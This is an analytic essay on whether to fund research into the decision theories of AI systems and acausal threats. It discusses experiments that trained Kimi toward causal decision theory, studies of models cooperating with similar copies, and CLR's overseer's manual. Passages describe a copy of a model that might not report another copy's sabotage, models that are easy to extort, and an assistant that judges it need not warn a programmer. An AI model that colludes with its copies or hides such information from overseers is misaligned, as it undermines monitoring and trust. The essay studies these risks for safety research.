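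After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. On 130 decision theory questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two switched the other way. The researchers simplified the setting so they could observe the effect with few resources. They don't know how large it would be in commercial training, and further training might easily reverse it.

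It also isn't clear that the change would make a model easier to extort. As in the monument example, a follower of CDT ignores acausal threats, while a follower of EDT may well give in. CDT is riskier in ordinary conflict, where an agent that hasn't committed to refusing may give in once it receives a credible threat. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, each chose functional decision theory all 100 times. That theory recommends refusing blackmail, but a model can endorse a theory and still apply it badly.

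The Manifund team argues for acting early because mistakes could last. An agent that favours one decision theory, such as causal decision theory (CDT), will want its successors to favour it too. AI systems could also pass their views on to people, most of whom have never thought about the subject. Manifund donors were therefore paying partly to keep the question open until someone can answer it well.

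### What this implies for funding

Nobody should give money because they are afraid of an acausal threat. Roko's imaginary AI wanted donations, so donating out of fear would give it what it wanted and make similar targets look more likely to yield. If work on existential risk deserves the money, it deserves it for other reasons. Research meant to protect people today from acausal threats would also achieve little, because their inability to model the extortionist already protects them.

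The possibility that future AI systems will mishandle threats justifies some spending, though the evidence supports only modest amounts. The most useful projects would measure how models behave before trying to change them. We don't yet know which decision theory would leave an AI system safest, and a project that pushed models towards evidential decision theory could make them better at cooperating but also easier to extort. Thomas Larsen's worry that progress might do harm is therefore especially relevant here.

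The Kimi researchers suggest a project that a funder could check. One team would look for more realistic training that pushes a model towards CDT, and another would test remedies, such as the inoculation prompting that CLR helped to develop. If realistic training had almost no such effect, one of the main reasons for urgency would disappear. Research on hasty commitments is also reasonable to fund, because such commitments could also trap AI systems in ordinary contact with each other.

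The Manifund team has also considered developing a policy for how AI systems should handle requests for potentially harmful information about acausal interactions. This could be cheap, but a funder would need to consider whether the policy might draw attention to the subject, as Yudkowsky's ban did.

A small donor may have more influence here than in most of AI safety. On Manifund, Larsen wrote that Good Ventures, which provided much of Open Philanthropy's money, doesn't fund this type of work, although Open Philanthropy might still recommend it to other donors. If he's right, a grant is unlikely to replace money that would have come anyway. That strengthens the case for funding a good proposal, but it doesn't make a threat from another universe more credible.

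## Can the research wait for more capable AI systems?

Someone who expects future AI systems to face acausal threats may still see no reason to fund research on the problem now, because the money seems better spent on alignment. If people succeed in aligning advanced AI, they can ask it how to deal with distant agents, and it will probably answer better than a handful of researchers could today. If they fail, the researchers' work won't affect what the AI does.

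A donor who thinks delay is risky may still have reason to wait. Suppose AI assistants will eventually make each dollar of this research ten times as productive, and let *q* be the chance that the important choices become irreversible before then. A dollar saved produces 10(1 − *q*) units of progress on average, and a dollar spent now produces 1, so the donor should wait unless *q* is above 90%. If the assistants only double productivity, the donor should wait unless *q* is above 50%.

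This assumes that the research is equally useful whenever it happens. But some work is useful because it lowers *q*, for instance by stopping a company from training its AI to hold a view that the AI will never reconsider, and that work can't wait. The Manifund proposal for acausal research bases much of its case for urgency on this point. The team wants people and AI systems to be able to think carefully about decision theory later, "without naïve views already being implicitly or explicitly locked in".

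The team argues that an AI system's decision theory may depend on its early training. Reinforcement learning with several agents mostly leads to behavior that fits causal decision theory (CDT). Developers rarely think about decision theory, so they may not notice this effect. Acausal interactions may also begin while AI systems are still bad at the subject, which would make the research urgent even if training mistakes were easy to reverse.

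### Why an early mistake might last

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has good reason to turn itself into a one-boxer before Newcomb's predictor scans it, as does a person who expects to meet the predictor next week. If the AI's first chance to rewrite itself comes after the scan, under CDT it should keep taking both boxes.

An agent that starts with CDT and keeps improving itself this way ends up with a decision theory that the Manifund team calls "Son-of-CDT". The agent then takes into account predictions that its rewrite can influence, but ignores every other correlation. A civilization in another universe can never observe the rewrite, so the agent has no reason to cooperate with that civilization, however intelligent the agent becomes.

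This is a good argument about an ideal agent. The team points out that other decision theories preserve themselves too, so a hasty commitment to evidential decision theory (EDT) could last just as long. It's less clear that the argument applies to language models, whose views on decision theory can change with the wording of a question. A model that endorses CDT only some of the time is unlikely to try hard to make its successors endorse it. Its views could still spread by accident if developers used its answers to train the next model.

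The team's hope that the work could help even if alignment fails is harder to defend. Developers would have to give the AI a good decision theory despite failing to give it the values they wanted. That could happen if training shaped a model's reasoning more reliably than its values, but this is a strong assumption.

### What models say about decision theory

Oesterheld and others published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* in 2024. Its capability questions have correct answers, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. Its attitude questions cover matters on which CDT and EDT disagree. For 130 of these, researchers can score an answer as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reproduces one question from the dataset, which mentions a 2013 survey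 in which LessWrong users preferred one-boxing by about nine to one. The question then asks which theory the model agrees with more, taking the survey into account.

Models that did better on the capability questions also gave answers more favorable to EDT. One possible explanation is that all models lean slightly towards EDT and the more capable ones make fewer mistakes in following that preference. The researchers tested this with groups of questions about the same scenario. A model's overall capability still helped predict its attitude to a scenario after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario, so this explanation doesn't fully account for the correlation.

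Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in newer Claude models. Anthropic also found that giving the models more computation to answer improved their understanding and increased their agreement with EDT.

The result about computation matters more for the question of waiting, because it compares each model with itself. It suggests that better reasoning may lead models away from CDT rather than leave them stuck with it. However, the paper that introduced the dataset reports that a similar check on the newest models was too noisy to conclude much from. It also reports that the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT was 0.97 among Anthropic's models but only 0.55 among OpenAI's. If capability alone moved models towards EDT, the developer probably wouldn't matter so much, so something in how each company trains its models may explain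 the difference.

A "CDT" answer doesn't necessarily show support for CDT. Cooper reviewed the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT and set aside 16 for this reason. On 13 of the remaining 17, Cooper thinks EDT and functional decision theory give the same answer, so a preference for functional decision theory can't explain the model's response.

In one of the questions Cooper set aside, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's new agent will learn to act more as CDT recommends than as EDT recommends. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That isn't much evidence of support for CDT, since the assistant could have other reasons for saying nothing. But the scenario is close to the one the Manifund team fears.

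### Does training push models towards CDT?

The best direct evidence is the experiment that pushed Kimi towards CDT by training it on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers used 32 prompts and 70 rounds of training. In one prompt, two copies of the model each run a market stall and decide whether to hold or cut their prices.

The change seems to have been fairly shallow. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 responses before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma, it never answered yes, before or after. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the model seemed to reason its way back to the view that cooperation is rational. On the question about the LessWrong survey, the share of CDT answers rose from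 about 12% to 25%, a smaller increase than when the researchers asked which theory was correct.

The view isn't locked in, since it mostly disappears when someone mentions an internet forum. A reader of the experiment who generally prefers functional decision theory also thought the theory should probably recommend defection in this setting. If so, part of what Kimi learned may have been that defection was the right answer to the exercise.

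Companies already use a lot of reinforcement learning, and many of their models still lean towards EDT. The post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggests several possible reasons, including that human raters reward one-boxing because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative, and that one-boxing is correct. If the raters are responsible, the Manifund team is right that developers can shape a model's decision theory by accident, but may be wrong about which theory the training favours.

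At least one developer, Anthropic, says it tests decision-theoretic reasoning because this may indicate how future models will deal with copies of themselves. The test covers only agreement with causal and evidential decision theory, even though some models' stated preference is for functional decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out the following month, lists no decision theory evaluation in its table of contents, so the company doesn't appear to report on the subject for every model.

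A developer could also knowingly choose CDT. The Manifund team recognizes that companies might train AI systems towards CDT to make them easier to control. It thinks this could be compatible with its own aims, for example if companies trained only particular systems this way, but it doesn't expect them to take the necessary care by default.

### Are early interactions a danger?

There is no evidence that present AI systems deal with other universes, and they probably can't model distant agents well enough to start doing so. But researchers can test how models behave when they know little about another agent except how similar it is to them. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends on this judgment.

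Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, using a score from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% (70% of the time) and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

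The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from, such as personality tests, moral dilemmas or random coin tosses. A score based on coin tosses doesn't predict how the other player will behave, yet Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 treated it as a reason to cooperate. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B did better, but they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100%.

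Models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. Their answers on a very difficult exam often differed, and when Kundu and colleagues calculated the similarity score from those answers, the models nearly always defected. When the models instead estimated their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning, they captured about 62% of the possible gain from cooperation.

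Cooperation benefited both players here, but a model that assumes everyone reasons as it does would be easy to exploit. This gives some support to the Manifund team's fear that systems will act on acausal reasoning before they can do it well. A model can favor EDT and still misjudge the evidence that EDT relies on. However, the researchers tested several relatively cheap models and acknowledge that these mistakes may disappear as models improve.

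The study's funders included the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures and Jaan Tallinn's donor-advised fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. Some of these funders also supported the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). They are paying for research on evidential reasoning as part of Cooperative AI, and donors can find that research worthwhile without believing in acausal trade.

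### A manual for the people in charge

If we leave the hard questions to later AI systems, someone has to supervise those systems while they answer. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has worked internally on an "overseer's manual" for preventing high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade. CLR says it summarized parts of that work for its collaborators in 2025. One summary was a post about ways AI systems might need to become wiser.

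The post starts from the attractive idea that AI systems should become wiser before doing anything irreversible in unfamiliar territory. One kind of wisdom is the ability to deal with urgent risks in time, but the post focuses mostly on another kind, which is having clear views about what would count as a catastrophic mistake.

An AI can learn that it plays chess badly by losing. It can't learn in the same way that it was wrong to trade with another universe. Two AI systems could agree on all the observable facts and still disagree about whether the trade was a mistake, because they have different standards for reasonable beliefs or decisions. The post lists eight subjects on which this could happen:

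| Subject | Example of a question an AI might face |
|---|---|
| Philosophical method | When is a change of mind progress, and when is it drift or manipulation? |
| Theory of knowledge | What makes a belief reasonable if evidence can't settle the matter? |
| Ontology, the study of what exists | Is an agent a single running program, or the same algorithm wherever it runs? |
| Unawareness | How should a plan allow for possibilities that nobody has thought of? |
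| Limited reasoning | How should an agent decide if it can't work out everything its beliefs imply? |
| Anthropics, or reasoning from the fact that one is making an observation | What does "I am observing this" reveal about the rest of the world? |
| Decision theory | Should an agent judge individual acts or whole policies? |
| Uncertainty about standards | What should an agent do if it can't choose between two theories of rational belief? |

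To answer these questions, an AI already needs some idea of what a good answer looks like. If that idea is poor, further thought may only build on the mistake. Ordinary signs of alignment might not reveal the problem, because an AI could have no wish to seize power, excel at every task with a checkable answer, and still start with philosophical standards its developers would reject.

For example, an AI might promise to do whatever the wisest version of its present self would want, and define wisdom partly by its current method of assigning probabilities. If it later decides that the method is wrong, the promise still binds it to the old one. According to the post, it is better to make commitments that an agent can revise as its understanding improves, but it isn't obvious how to specify them for real agents.

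This is the most convincing reason not to leave everything for later. It doesn't mean researchers must answer all eight sets of questions now, and philosophers have argued about some of them for centuries. A more realistic goal is to give an AI's overseers a short list of commitments the AI shouldn't make yet. The post leaves open how much of this work is worth doing in advance.

The Manifund team is taking a middle course by preparing AI assistants for the research. In *Chi Nguyen's Shortform*, Nguyen (2025) asked volunteers to write critiques of arguments about decision theory and other philosophical topics, so the team could train a language model to tell good critiques from bad ones. But the team planned to label the critiques itself, so the model would learn the team's idea of a good argument.

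### How early work could backfire

Some attempts to prevent conflict could make it worse. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk studied when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, though its annual review mentions the research without describing the cases. In a hypothetical example, a company trains its AI to accept a mild substitute for war whatever the other side does. A rival now has less to lose from a conflict, so it makes larger demands. After a few bad deals, the company turns the feature off, and its competitors decide never to try it.

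CLR studies the danger as part of its work on strategic readiness, where it also asks which real-world developments would show that it's safe to proceed. So CLR itself thinks some of its proposals should wait, though for better conditions and not necessarily for better AI.

Making models less favorable to causal decision theory carries its own risk, since a copy that follows evidential decision theory might not report another copy's sabotage. Anthropic also recognizes this problem with having such models monitor copies of themselves, though it notes that other agents might find them easier to cooperate with. If the Manifund team succeeded too early, its work could weaken a safeguard that developers need while they still can't be sure their systems are aligned.

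Knowledge can also be harmful in bargaining, as in a commitment race. CLR's post on wisdom gives this as a possible reason for people not to learn more about the details of acausal trade. Research on which questions to avoid might therefore be safer than research on the questions themselves.

### What a funder can't check

The public Manifund proposal briefly lists reasons for urgency, and individuals can ask the team for a longer paper on the subject. The team also says that outside organizations have shown some interest in its ideas, and offers details on request. A serious donor can ask for both, but may not learn what an informed critic thought of the paper. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise says that much of its research on when to act is still not public.

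There are sensible reasons to keep some papers private. A detailed account of how SPIs fail could help someone who wants them to fail. But the private papers cover whether the work is urgent and whether it is safe, and the decision to fund it now mostly depends on those questions. A donor can evaluate the published game theory and the experiments on language models without anyone's permission, but for much of the rest she has to trust the researchers or ask people who know them.

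One solution would be to pay a skeptical decision theorist to read the private papers and publish a verdict without the sensitive details. The reviewer should have no plans to work with the team, which is hard to arrange in a field this small. A funder would learn more from even a one-page statement of which arguments the reviewer found sound than she can learn now.

### Testing whether early choices last

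A better experiment could replace some of this trust. Researchers could train one copy of a model towards CDT and another towards EDT, then give both the same large amount of ordinary training. They could measure the models' views before and after using the 130 attitude questions and actual decisions in games.

Suppose one copy starts out giving 60 CDT-only answers and the other 20, a gap of 40. If ordinary training leaves them at 42 and 38, nine tenths of the gap has disappeared, and a donor can worry much less about early accidents. If they end at 55 and 25, three quarters of the gap remains, as we would expect if the Manifund team is right.

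The researchers could also let each copy write or grade training data for a fresh model that has had neither treatment. If the fresh models inherited the difference, that would be evidence that a decision theory can spread to successors. They could also give both copies more time to think. If the CDT-trained copy then stopped endorsing CDT, better reasoning might be enough to correct the mistake. If it produced cleverer defenses of CDT instead, there would be less reason to rely on smarter AI.

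Some of this research could be fairly cheap, because the Kimi researchers have already published a reference to their trained model, and another group with access to it could try to reverse the change. Finding no lasting effects in Kimi wouldn't rule them out in future systems, especially ones that can choose how to train their own successors. But it would make it harder to justify funding urgent attempts to change models' decision theory rather than continued testing.
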